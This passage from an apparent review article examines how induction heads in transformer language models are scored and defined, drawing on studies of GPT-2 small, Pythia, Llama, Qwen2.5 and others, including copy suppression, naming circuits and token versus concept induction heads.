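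The study also gives some evidence that heads with high scores form a single category. In Pythia-14M, the most influential texts for the top three induction heads overlapped heavily with one another, but much less with those for three other heads. Adding texts selected for one induction head also strengthened the others, and withholding those texts weakened the others. Many of these texts were extremely repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX and strings of nearly meaningless characters. In two larger models, OLMo-2 1B and 7B, the top texts tended to repeat a template instead of an exact string, for example a list of television episodes in which only the number changes.

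Chen and colleagues also link the heads to in-context learning. When they withheld the influential texts, the heads formed more slowly and the models gained less from context on Wikipedia articles. Adding copies of those texts sped up the heads' formation and increased the gain from context. They call this direct causal evidence, although they allow that hidden confounders remain possible. One possible confounder is that very repetitive text also teaches a model other ways of using context. Their measure of in-context learning also differs from the 2022 paper's. It compares the loss at the 500th token with the average over the first 50, so it includes some early gains that the 2022 paper's comparison with the 50th token leaves out.

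### Value-weighted and modality-specific scores

An attention weight can overstate how much a head reads from a position. A head that finds no match often attends to the start token, where the vector it reads may be close to zero. A value-weighted score corrects for this by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector the head would read from that position.

Suppose that in the "tin oak fig" table this length is 0.1 for the start token and 1 for everything else. In the last row, the start token then counts for 0.05 instead of 0.50, and the right target has 0.25 out of a total of 0.55, or 45%. Weighting every row this way raises the score from 0.55 to 0.69. The new score is a better estimate of where the head's output comes from, but it still doesn't test for copying, since a long vector could just as well lower the target's logit.

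Scores can also depend on which part of the vocabulary the test uses. In *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) examined SpiritLM, a version of the text model Llama-2-7B further trained on a mixture of text and speech. They scored its heads on random strings of 50 tokens, repeated four times. The strings contained text tokens, speech tokens (each standing for 25 milliseconds of audio) or a mixture of both. The set of high-scoring heads was similar for all three kinds of string, but the strength of the scores varied.

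They also scored the heads on real prompts, in which the model sees two sentences in both written and spoken form and must then speak a third. For each repeated token, they measured each head's attention to the token that followed its earlier occurrence, then averaged the results separately for speech and text. Only 25 heads were in the top 50 for both. Ranking heads by text alone would have missed half of the top 50 speech heads, including some that mattered a great deal when the researchers zeroed heads and retested the model.

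The "keep calm" problem recurs with real prompts, since a head could attend to the right token only because that token is a plausible next word. Pouw and colleagues compared the scores with attention to a randomly chosen earlier token. This helps to identify heads that spread their attention widely, but a head that favours plausible next words would still look like a prefix matcher. Random strings gave a similar distribution of scores across the heads, which is more reassuring.

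### Where to draw the line

Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements form a continuum, although they see a clear subset of heads that score far above chance. They also report a sharper distribution of scores in their small models than in the full-size ones. The boundary between induction heads and other heads is therefore harder to place in the full-size models, which are the ones the broad thesis is about.

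The studies differ in both the test and the rule for selecting heads:

| | Text used for prefix matching | Test of the head's output | Heads selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 random tokens, four copies, start token | Copying score | No cut-off in the definition |
| Doan and colleagues | 50 random tokens, four copies | None | Top 3% |
| Pouw and colleagues | Real prompts, checked against random strings | None | Top 50 each for speech and text |
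| Chen and colleagues | 8 to 20 random tokens, two copies | Contribution to the correct logit | Mainly the strongest head |

A percentage rule fixes the number of induction heads in advance. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in Doan and colleagues, has 1,024 heads, so taking the top 2% would label about 20 of them. Pythia-160M has 144 heads, so the same rule would label 3, whether they scored 0.9 or 0.2. It would even label 3 heads in a snapshot from the start of training, before any induction heads had formed. Because the rule sets the share of heads it labels, it can't be used to test whether one model has a larger share of induction heads than another.

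A fixed threshold avoids this but can exclude heads that score well above the background level. In the Pythia models, Chen and colleagues put that level at about 0.1 and describe a formed induction head as stable at 0.4 to 0.5. At the end of the training interval they studied, the score was 0.51 in the 160-million-parameter model but 0.30 in the 70-million-parameter model. A threshold of 0.4 would exclude the smaller model's head, although it scores about three times the background level.

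Thresholds also don't transfer between tests. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available tokens would score almost 0.09 on 8 tokens written twice, but less than 0.02 on the much longer text that Olsson and colleagues used. Varying the string length, as Chen and colleagues do, still has an advantage because it rules out heads that always attend a fixed distance back. When every string has 25 tokens, the right target is always 24 positions back, so a head that always attended there would get a high score without matching anything, though such a head is unlikely.

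Further training can also change scores. Pouw and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B generally scores higher on random strings than SpiritLM does, and suggest that the extra training on speech may have weakened induction. Under a fixed threshold, SpiritLM would have fewer induction heads, whereas always taking the top 50 heads would give 50 in each model. Individual heads can also become induction heads or stop being them. When Chen and colleagues altered the training data of Pythia-160M, one head's score fell by 0.26 and it stopped behaving as an induction head, while the scores of others rose.

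The choice of cutoff score also affects what an experiment can show about the heads above it. Doan and colleagues count 31 induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model ten labelled examples and asked it to recognise patterned strings of letters such as "XHXH". Removing the highest-scoring head made little difference, but removing the top three lowered recall on the patterned strings by 75 to 77 percentage points. Recall was then so low that removing more heads could barely reduce it, so the experiment gives almost no information about the other 28.

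## What a high score leaves open about a head

A high score on repeated random tokens does not by itself show that a head is part of the two-head circuit, or that it completes repeated patterns in ordinary text. Redwood Research found that even in a small attention-only model, the circuit left out much of what the heads use. For a head in the middle layers of a model with billions of parameters, the score gives little information about how the head finds its match. A writer who introduces induction heads by their circuit and then credits them with most in-context learning in large models has changed definitions.

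A head's behavior on random strings may also be a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary text, where it might combine several cues, such as grammar, topic and who did what. Random strings have none of these cues, so the head may match and copy only because they are missing. Judging a neuron on a narrow set of texts would cause the same problem. If so, a high score is a good reason to study a head, but it doesn't adequately describe what the head does.

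"Falling back" on induction could mean two things, though. A head might have separate behaviours, with induction appearing only when the others have nothing to work on. Or it might apply one general matching rule, of which exact repetition is the simplest case, and then the random test gives a fair but incomplete picture. The answer may differ from head to head, so researchers have had to examine heads individually. Most of this work uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads. (A label such as 5.1 gives the layer and then the head, both counted from zero.)

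### Induction on ordinary text

Some heads do seem to treat random and ordinary text alike. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, give a detailed example from a two-layer model with MLPs. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, ideally each with a single meaning. One feature in this model activates when "board" should come next by induction, for instance at the second "black" in a text that has already mentioned a blackboard. Nearly all of the feature's activation comes from head 1.6, which they had identified as an induction head.

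On a repeated random string, the feature was active only where "board" was due to come next. To test whether it was active whenever "board" was likely, the researchers wrote a sentence about a student running her fingernails down a chalk-, where the model confidently predicts "board". The feature stayed inactive until they mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the sentence. They also searched a million tokens of text for places where the literal pattern occurred but the feature was inactive. They checked all 68 cases they found, and "board" was clearly the wrong continuation in these, often because another token had a stronger match.

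Kissane and colleagues then looked for similar features for other tokens. They found 586 that came mainly from head 1.6, and 450 of these passed a crude test for induction on ordinary text. Of 500 features to which the head contributed little, 3 passed. This is good evidence that head 1.6 does on ordinary text what it does on random tokens. But in a two-layer model, few later components could use the head's output for other purposes, whereas many could use the output of a head in a middle layer of GPT-2 small.

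### High scorers in a naming task

GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model does this for many sentences of this form. Their main tool, path patching, replaces one head's output along a particular route with the output it would have produced for a sentence containing three unrelated names. They measured how this changed the difference between the two names' logits, which averages 3.56 in the intact model.

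At the second "John", heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", the word that followed the first "John". This is the attention pattern of literal induction, and copying would promote "went" as the next word. In the naming task, their output instead carries information about where the first "John" appeared. At the end of the sentence, heads in layers 7 and 8 read this information from the second "John" and pass it to three "name movers", heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which then attend to "Mary" instead of the first "John" and raise the logit of "Mary".

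Wang and colleagues separated information about position from information about the name itself. They replaced the outputs of the induction heads, together with those of heads that attend directly to the first "John", with outputs from sentences with different position information. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as altering the heads in layers 7 and 8 did. Using outputs from sentences with different names in the same places had less than 8% of that effect.

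The name movers also depart from literal induction. The prompt ends with "to", and "the" followed the earlier "to". A head that matched only the current token would attend to "the", but the name movers attend mostly to "Mary".

Yet on repeated random tokens, the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 look much like 5.5 and 6.9. In Wang and colleagues' charts, all four appear to rank in the top 10% of heads for both prefix matching and copying. They make a weaker claim about copying in the text, where they say that 5.5 and 6.9 are among the 20 heads (the top 14%) that contribute most to the correct next token. The behavioural definition would therefore put all four heads in one category, although 9.6 and 9.9 depend on what 5.5 and 6.9 supply.

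Later experiments by Kissane and colleagues suggest that the position information is roughly that this name appeared earlier, before or after an "and". Wang and colleagues had expected it to be mostly the distance between the two mentions of "John". Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second mention with outputs from sentences that had different names, different absolute positions and a different distance between the mentions. This preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured against zeroing those outputs, as long as the repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved about 43%, and other substitutes ranged from 29% for "including" to 68% for "plus".

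Head 5.5 could be described as still doing induction here, with later layers using its output for something else. That seems right for the matching half of induction, since the head attends exactly where the rule requires. But it does not contribute to the prediction by copying "went", and a copying score would miss its indirect contribution.

### A head that lowers the logit of the matched token

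GPT-2 small also contains heads that attend to the token induction would predict and make it less likely. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied the strongest of these, head 10.7. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict another "love". Head 10.7 attends to the "love" in the prompt and lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

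In the string "tin oak fig tin oak", induction heads in earlier layers predict "fig" as the next token, so head 10.7 should attend to the earlier "fig" and lower its logit. It would then attend like an induction head but have the opposite effect. McDougall and colleagues found that 10.7 did suppress the correct token on repeated random strings, more strongly than any other head in the model. Olsson and colleagues' definition excludes such a head because it fails the copying test, but a score based on attention alone could include it.

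The weights of 10.7 also match tokens differently from those of the induction circuit. The query comes largely from what the model is currently predicting, and the key comes from the earlier token itself. McDougall and colleagues checked this by using the vector that represents a prediction of each token as a query, and the early-layer representation of every token as a key. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, a token's query matched its own key most strongly. They also calculated the head's output after attending to each token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most.

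Head 10.7 can appear to match prefixes without input from a previous-token head. Other heads match the prefix, and 10.7 responds to their prediction.

To estimate how much of the head's work this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else it does. They kept only its ability to lower the logit of a token it attends to, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model:

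$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{removed}}}$$

Here $\overline{D}$ is the average KL divergence (a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another) from the intact model's predictions. The numerator is its value when only the head's copy suppression remains, and the denominator is its value when an average replaces the head's whole direct output. The result was 76.9% on ordinary web text. This is an unusually full account of a head's everyday role, though it doesn't explain when the head activates or how strongly.

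A random-token test is misleading about the head's role. The head looks harmful there because it makes the correct answer less likely, but it reduces the model's average loss on ordinary text. In "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", for example, it helps the model predict "passwords" by suppressing a third "Adobe".

Copy suppression also complicates ablation. If researchers remove a head that was predicting a repeated token, head 10.7 has less to suppress, which makes up for part of the loss. In the naming task, 10.7 and a similar head, 11.10, accounted for 39% of the compensation after McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers. The same could happen when researchers ablate induction heads.

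### Several tasks in one head

Head 10.7 has one main role, but most heads in GPT-2 small seem to have several. Kissane and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer's attention outputs and estimated how much of every feature came from each head. A feature is a direction in the combined output of the layer's 12 heads, so it divides into 12 slices, one per head. The share of feature *i* that belongs to head *k* is the length of that head's slice, divided by the total length of all the slices:

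$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

For each of the 144 heads, they inspected the ten features with the largest shares. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads. They conclude that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks.

This figure is rough because it depends on human judgement about which features belong together and on how broadly one defines a task. Head 5.10, for example, counts as having several roles because its features respond to unrelated subjects, although all ten track the general context of the text. The method also covers only features that come mostly from a single head. But ten features are few, so a head with ten related ones may still do something else. Kissane and colleagues therefore treat the figure as a lower bound.

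They confirmed one case without the autoencoder. Head 10.2 copies digits, such as the second "8" in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also helps complete the random-looking characters at the end of web addresses. Ablating it reduced performance on each task more than ablating any other head in its layer did. The digit copying closely resembles induction, but completing an address that has not appeared before is a different behavior.

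High-scoring heads vary in how much they do besides induction. Based on each head's most prominent features, Kissane and colleagues describe 5.5, 6.9 and 7.10 simply as induction heads, 7.2 as "non-standard induction", and 9.9 as a head that mostly copies names, with some induction. In larger models, Olsson and colleagues found high-scoring heads that also translate. For several of these heads, induction appears to be their most prominent behavior on ordinary text, not just a by-product of the test, but the score does not distinguish them from heads like 9.9.

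### Matching more than one token

Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are in the same layer and both complete repeated strings, but the features that Kissane and colleagues attributed to 5.1 suggested that it needs a longer match. If "tin oak fig" appeared earlier in the text, 5.5 can complete the string with "fig" when only "oak" is repeated, while 5.1 usually needs "tin oak" to be repeated.

They tested this on random tokens by varying how many tokens before the target were repeated. With one repeated token, head 5.1 gave the right target less than 0.3 of its attention on average, while head 5.5 gave it about 0.7. With two or more, head 5.1's share also rose above 0.7. Longer matches also sharply increased head 5.1's direct effect on the correct logit but hardly changed head 5.5's.

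The difference appears on ordinary text too. Kissane and colleagues took real passages in which at least two tokens were repeated and replaced the earlier of the two with a random token, so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the target fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. They also randomly sampled places where each head attended strongly to something other than the start token. These were mostly longer matches for 5.1 and mostly one-token matches for 5.5.

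The standard test doesn't reveal this difference, because nearly every token in a repeated copy has a match at least two tokens long, so both heads would score well. The two heads behave differently in ordinary text, where single words often recur without the words that came before them. Such specialisation may partly explain why models have so many induction heads that look redundant. It isn't universal, though. Kissane and colleagues point out that earlier work found longer matching in both induction heads of a two-layer attention-only model.

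Akyürek and colleagues reported related "n-gram heads" in 2024 (an n-gram is a run of *n* tokens). They trained transformers from scratch on strings from artificial formal languages and found heads that match two tokens and copy the token that followed them, according to *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025). The behavioural definition would cover such heads, but a definition based on the minimal two-head circuit would not.

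### Choosing between earlier matches

A token may have been followed by different tokens earlier in the text. If a text mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, the rule [A][B] … [A] → [B] doesn't determine which word should follow the next "San". Even when a phrase repeats exactly, a head could attend to any of the earlier copies.

Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row and looked at induction heads in layer 15. Head 15.1 attended mostly to the latest copy and 15.6 to the first, while 15.4 divided its attention roughly equally among all the copies. Head 15.7 also used all the copies, but attended to the words around the target as well. These preferences don't affect a score that adds up a head's attention to all the correct targets.

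When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the words of the third copy, heads 15.4 and 15.7 almost stopped attending to it. The copy still contained the right words, but their order no longer helped predict what came next. This test used one phrase in one model, so it shows that such behaviour exists but not how common it is.

Saanum and colleagues studied the same question more systematically. They put a small set of random tokens into several fixed orders, called chunks, and repeated the chunks in a shuffled sequence. For example, the chunks might be "tin oak fig", "oak fig tin" and "fig oak tin". "Oak" is followed by "fig" in two of them and by "tin" in the other, so a model has to use what came before "oak" to predict the next token. The main experiments used four chunks of eight tokens, each repeated eight times. A harder version also put the chunks into fixed orders, so predicting the start of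 the next chunk could require information from before the current one.

Saanum and colleagues identified induction heads with the usual score, on random strings written twice. Some of these heads, mostly in later layers, increasingly attended to successors from the right kind of chunk as the sequence went on. They call these heads "adaptive". Other heads, mostly in earlier layers, never developed this preference and are called "static". A high score on the usual test did not separate the two groups, because each token in a string written twice has only one successor.

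To test whether the models relied on these heads, Saanum and colleagues set the outputs of all the induction heads to zero. Accuracy fell to chance in the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. It also fell sharply in the 3-billion-parameter model, but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads at random had little effect. The usual score therefore finds heads that matter for more than simple repetition. But these sequences also consist of random tokens, so the experiment doesn't show how much the models rely on the heads in ordinary text.

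Some of the apparent learning also has a simpler explanation. With only four orders of eight tokens, a match of two or three tokens will usually identify the chunk. A head that always used the longest available match would improve during the sequence because it had more earlier chunks to match. This would be more than literal induction on one token, but it would not require the head to infer which contexts exist. The harder sequences are better evidence of something more elaborate, because a short match often does not determine what follows at the end of a chunk.

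Saanum and colleagues also wrote 16 ordinary passages in which a word has two possible successors, and tested each in two orders. In one, the narrator visits San Antonio and sees the Alamo, visits San Francisco and sees the Golden Gate Bridge, and then says that after seeing the Alamo "I realized how much I liked San". An adaptive head, 19.3, attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a static head, 2.3, attended about equally to both. The words just before the final "San" don't match those before either earlier mention, so longer prefix matching can't explain why 19.3 attended more to "Antonio".

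This doesn't show that head 19.3 computes the answer. The model may already be predicting "Antonio" by layer 19, either from the text or from what it learned about the Alamo in training, and the head's attention may follow that prediction, much as head 10.7's attention does in GPT-2 small. Attention patterns alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Testing them would require changing the earlier prediction and checking whether the head's attention changes with it.

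### Context-sensitive heads with low scores

The opposite error is also possible, since a head may depend heavily on earlier text but do little on random strings. To look for such heads without assuming what they do, researchers take one head at a time, replace the distant part of the text it receives with part of an unrelated text, and measure how much worse the model predicts. In GPT-2 small, this method has found heads that are clearly sensitive to context but score low on the induction measures. The result is preliminary, and it isn't clear what these heads do. They might do something like induction that works only on meaningful text, or use context in some other way.

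Head 0.10 in the naming task shows how a test on random tokens can overlook a specialised head. Wang and colleagues found that it attends from the second "John" to the first, though less sharply than the other heads that detect repeated tokens. On repeated random strings, it didn't stand out as a duplicate detector. On web text, it mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to the earlier occurrence. Random strings contain few names, so a test averaged over random tokens hardly measures this behaviour. Such a test would also hardly measure induction in a head that did it only for names or only for code.

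Kissane and colleagues note that heads other than 1.6 in their two-layer model may do something like induction for some tokens and still fail the random-token test. We can't tell from a low score whether a head does induction on ordinary text, and the answer affects the broad thesis. If low-scoring heads do induction there, an experiment that removes only high scorers will underestimate how much induction contributes. If they do something else, then in-context learning depends on heads that are not induction heads.

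### Checking the mechanism in larger models

Researchers can now test parts of the circuit in models where multiplying weight matrices doesn't give a full answer. Wang and colleagues did this for the induction heads in GPT-2 small. They changed what each earlier head contributed to the keys at the word after the first "John", and left its other effects alone. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 mattered most. On random strings, these two heads also attended to the previous token more than any others in the model, as K-composition with a previous-token head predicts.

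They ran the same test on the queries at the second "John" and found no head with a significant effect. Pointer arithmetic works through the query, so this result counts against it as the main mechanism for these heads in this task. The result doesn't contradict Olsson and colleagues' evidence for pointer arithmetic in GPT-2, since the mechanism may operate in other heads, on other texts or in other sizes of the model. It also doesn't establish the whole circuit. Path patching lets information pass through the MLPs between two heads, so it shows that one head depends on another but not what happens to the information on the way. Wang and colleagues say they did not do the fuller weight analysis that Elhage and colleagues had used.

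Saanum and colleagues found that a previous-token head in Qwen2.5-1.5B can carry information about more than the previous token. They trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on each head's output to predict whether the current chunk was of the same type as the one before. The probes were more than 90% accurate for several heads, including head 13.4, which attends only to the previous token. This is possible because earlier heads may already have moved information from further back to the position that head 13.4 reads.

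Saanum and colleagues then ablated 13.4 and examined the effect on 14.3, an induction head in the next layer. 14.3 still attended mostly to successors, but it almost completely lost the ability to choose those from the right kind of chunk. If 13.4 were its only source of information about previous tokens, 14.3 should have lost the ability to find successors at all. Other heads probably supplied the basic match, while 13.4 supplied the wider context. A diagram with one previous-token head and one induction head would not show this division of work.

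They also ablated every head whose output identified the chunk type with more than 85% accuracy. Prediction accuracy fell sharply, and the induction heads attended less to the right successors. This result is harder to interpret because the ablated group includes previous-token heads, and removing those could damage ordinary matching as well as the use of wider context. The experiment on 13.4 and 14.3 separates the two effects, so it is more informative, although it concerns only one pair of heads.

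*Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs* (Luick, 2024) tests for induction without choosing heads in advance. It slightly shrinks one input token's vector and measures how the change spreads to later positions. The text is a string of 64 random tokens written twice. In the shorter string "tin oak fig tin oak fig", changing the first "fig" should affect the second "oak" if the model uses induction, because the model predicts "fig" there. With 64 tokens, the effect should appear 63 positions after the changed token. If the model only detected duplicates, the effect would appear 64 positions later, at the token's second copy.

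Luick tested Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL. In Gemma, the strongest effect was at 64 positions in the early layers and moved to 63 mainly between about the 15th and 20th of its 26 layers. In GPT-2-XL, the change was smooth and spread over a wider range of the middle layers. In Llama, the strongest effect moved back and forth several times in the early layers before settling at 63. The three models therefore seem to build induction in different ways, though all three can complete a repeated string.

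In Gemma, MLPs contributed almost as much as attention to the growth of the signal at 63 positions. This suggests that a circuit made only of attention heads leaves out part of how the model turns a match into a prediction, although the MLPs may just amplify information that a head has already brought in, without finding the match themselves. Luick's method identifies the layers involved but not the heads or their connections, so it can't determine whether the high-scoring heads in those layers use the two-head circuit. All the tests used random tokens, so they also can't show whether those heads do the same work on ordinary text.

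## Fuzzy matching and translation by induction heads

If induction heads account for most in-context learning, some of them must do more than repeat exact tokens. Olsson and colleagues looked in their 40-layer model for heads that pass the random-token test and also complete patterns more loosely. They describe one head that copies literally and two that do something more abstract:

| Head | Layer | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
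|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 or 26 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

### Three heads in a 40-layer model

As expected, the literal copying head helps predict the later occurrences of "Dursley", "Potters" and "a small son" in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*. When the opening sentences appear again at the end, it helps predict them in full.

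Olsson and colleagues demonstrated the translation head by giving the model the sentence "This is the largest temple that I've ever seen" in English, then French, then German. As the model processes a later version, the head attends to the words in the earlier versions whose meaning should come next. Its attention mostly moves forward through the earlier versions as the model moves through the current one, but it jumps where the languages order their words differently or split them into different numbers of tokens.

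The pattern-matching head works on lines that Olsson and colleagues invented. Each line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a colon and a number that depends on the combination:

| | Animal | Fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Month | 0 | 1 |
| Colour | 2 | 3 |

The list might include "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", and after "purple frog:" the model should predict 2. Literal induction on one token doesn't help, because the current token is a colon and all four numbers have followed earlier colons. The head has to find an earlier line with the same combination of categories, such as a month and an animal. At "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish", which has the same label, and not to "grey bird", which shares a word but has a different label. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of its attention from the colons went to correct positions.

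If the four combinations are equally common, a head that spread its attention evenly over earlier labels would get about 25%, and one that could tell months from colours but not animals from fruits would get about 50%. The 65% therefore suggests that the head uses both words, though imperfectly. Some of the 65% could come from exact repetition, since words recur in the printed list and "March fish" appears twice, but repetition can't explain the match between "January bird" and "April fish".

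It isn't clear which layer this head is in. The paper's table of scores puts it in layer 8, but the text describes a head in layer 26, and the web and PDF versions have the same mismatch. This is probably a slip, but the layer affects how the head might recognise months and animals, because a head in layer 26 can draw on far more earlier processing than one in layer 8. Also, if the two numbers refer to different heads, the scores don't belong to the head that matched the patterns.

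### What three examples can show

Olsson and colleagues call these examples anecdotal and say the examples only make the broad thesis plausible. They were looking for heads that had both abilities, so finding some doesn't show how common such heads are. They report "many examples" of induction heads that translate, but don't give a count or say how many high-scoring heads only copy. The search would also have missed any head that translates but fails the random-token test.

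The translation head was not ablated either, so the model might translate just as well without it, or other heads might account for most of the model's ability to translate.

The translation head also copies much less strongly than the other two, though its score of 0.20 is still far above the chance level of about −0.85. Its direct effects favour the correct translation overall, but even when it attends to the matching word in another language, it doesn't always directly raise the correct translation's logit. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers process its output further, which would mean that other components do part of the translating.

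Olsson and colleagues argue that calling these heads "induction heads" does not stretch the term. They write that the comparison "is not a metaphor or a blurring of the definition", because the same heads copy random sequences by prefix matching. This is a good argument for these particular heads, assuming the layer mismatch is only a slip. It shows that one head can do both literal copying and abstract matching, but not that such heads do most of the abstract matching in a model.

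They offer two explanations of why one head would do both. Exact copying may be the simplest case of a general matching rule, just as translating English into English is copying. Or the head may behave differently depending on what it reads from the residual stream. It would match tokens when the information comes straight from the tokens, but the same weights would match meanings if earlier layers had given an English word and its French counterpart similar vectors.

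Both explanations could be true of the same head, and Olsson and colleagues ran no experiment to distinguish between them. Under either explanation, if the heads that copy literally also translate, removing them should damage both abilities.

### Separate scores for tokens and concepts

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, tested this by scoring the two abilities separately. Translating token by token is difficult because the French for "potatoes", for example, might take four tokens ("p", "ommes", "des", "terre") and the English two ("pot", "atoes"), with no correspondence between individual tokens. They proposed that, while token induction heads copy the next token, other heads copy the meaning of a whole word. They called these concept induction heads.

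"The Dual-Route Model of Induction" finds concept heads by looking for heads that carry information about more than the next token. Suppose that "waxwing" splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", and that the prompt is "tin oak fig waxwing", a line break, then "tin oak fig w". The next token should be "ax". In a corrupted version of the prompt, random tokens replace everything before the line break, so "waxwing" no longer appears.

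The researchers then took one head's output at the second "fig" in the intact prompt and inserted it at the same place in the corrupted one. At that position, the model's immediate task is to predict "w". If the inserted output makes "ax" more probable one step later, the head was probably carrying information about the whole word. Averaged over a set of words and names $C$, the score of head $h$ is

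$$\text{concept copying}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\left[P_h(c_2) - P(c_2)\right]$$

where $c_2$ is the second token of the word, $P$ is its probability in the corrupted prompt, and $P_h$ is its probability after the insertion. The set contained 1,024 subjects from a dataset of facts, such as the name "Paul Chambers". The score for token heads uses sequences $R$ of random tokens in place of words, and measures the first token:

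$$\text{token copying}(h) = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\left[P_h(r_1) - P(r_1)\right]$$

Feucht and colleagues calculated both scores for every head in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. The top heads for each score overlapped little. Across all heads, the two scores were negatively correlated in three models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b. A head could score well on the concept measure by copying arbitrary lists of tokens, so the researchers checked how strongly heads promoted the second token of a random sequence. The largest effects were at most a third the size of those for real words and names.

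The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens within a word. In "windowpane", which splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attend to "window" and concept heads to "ane". The last token is a sensible place to look for a word's meaning, because the model hasn't processed the whole word until then. In Llama-2-7b, token copying correlated with attention to the next token (0.63), and concept copying with attention to the last token of the word (0.44).

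Some of the separation may come from the method. A head's output at "fig" can affect the prediction at "w" only if heads in later layers pass it on, so a head in the last layer must get a concept score of zero. This favours earlier layers, where Feucht and colleagues found most concept heads. Token heads were more scattered and more likely to be in late layers. Even the best concept head in Llama-2-7b, 14.1, raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011 on average, about ten times as much as the runner-up. Rankings based on such small differences need confirmation from another test.

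Some heads act as both token heads and concept heads. Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b is the third-strongest token head, but it also attends to the ends of words. Head 13.23 is a concept head that also gives some attention to the next token (a score of 0.20). Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether a token or a word. Each model had a few heads in the top 64 of both the token and concept rankings. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 64 of two unrelated rankings would share about four heads by chance, so a few shared heads are weak evidence of a common ability.

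### Removing each kind of head

The ablations are the independent test. Feucht and colleagues gave the models numbered lists of ten words, followed by a second list that stopped after the number 10. Depending on the prompt, the second list translated the first into English, gave synonyms or antonyms, changed the capitalisation, repeated the words exactly, or repeated nonsense made of random tokens. They then replaced the outputs of the top heads in each ranking with their average outputs over ordinary documents, and measured how often the model still got the first token of the answer right.

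In Llama-2-7b, the results separate clearly:

| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Fails | Little effect |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little effect | Large drop |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |

If the same heads did both jobs, removing either group should have damaged both nonsense copying and translation. The result for English words is also consistent with separate heads. A model can copy "windowpane" either token by token or through its meaning, so either group can make up for the loss of the other.

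Word length might explain part of this, since the concept score selects heads that help with multi-token words. Feucht and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with words of a fixed length. The separation was weaker for single-token words but still visible. They think token heads may help with translation when each word is a single token.

Feucht and colleagues also asked the models to copy whole sentences after removing the top 32 token heads. Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase. It turned "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines" and "in many cases" into "many times", but kept most of the meaning. Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. They compare this with deep dyslexia, a condition in which a reader may see "canary" and say "parrot".

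These examples are striking but selected, so the list experiments, with 1,024 prompts per task, are better evidence. The researchers chose to ablate 32 heads because that number produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether. Llama-3-8b was the only model whose rewritten code was correct. On word lists, the same ablation led Llama-2-7b to write sentences containing the words, while OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b failed to copy any of them.

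The separation also varies between models. Llama-3-8b behaved much like Llama-2-7b, although changing the capitalisation seemed to depend on both kinds of head. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also damaged nonsense copying, which suggests more overlap. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this, but point out that Pythia trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the others on at least 2 trillion, so its two kinds of head may still be partly fused. In snapshots from OLMo's training, some of its best concept heads had high token-copying scores earlier on, which gives this idea some support. The pattern was less clear in Pythia.

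Two later papers report results that fit the split, although their evidence is more indirect. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) found that the induction heads Feucht and colleagues had identified in Llama-2-7b respond most strongly when a phrase is repeated word for word. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) looked for heads whose attention best forecasts the next token. The top 40 all attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which is the literal rule.

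### Changing the word without changing the language

Ablation shows that translation depends on concept heads, but it doesn't show what they contribute. To find out, Feucht and colleagues moved the heads' outputs from one translation prompt to another. In an example from their project page, the first prompt is to translate the Spanish "niño" ("child") into Italian, and the second is to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. When they inserted the concept heads' outputs from the first prompt into the second, the model produced the Chinese word for "child".

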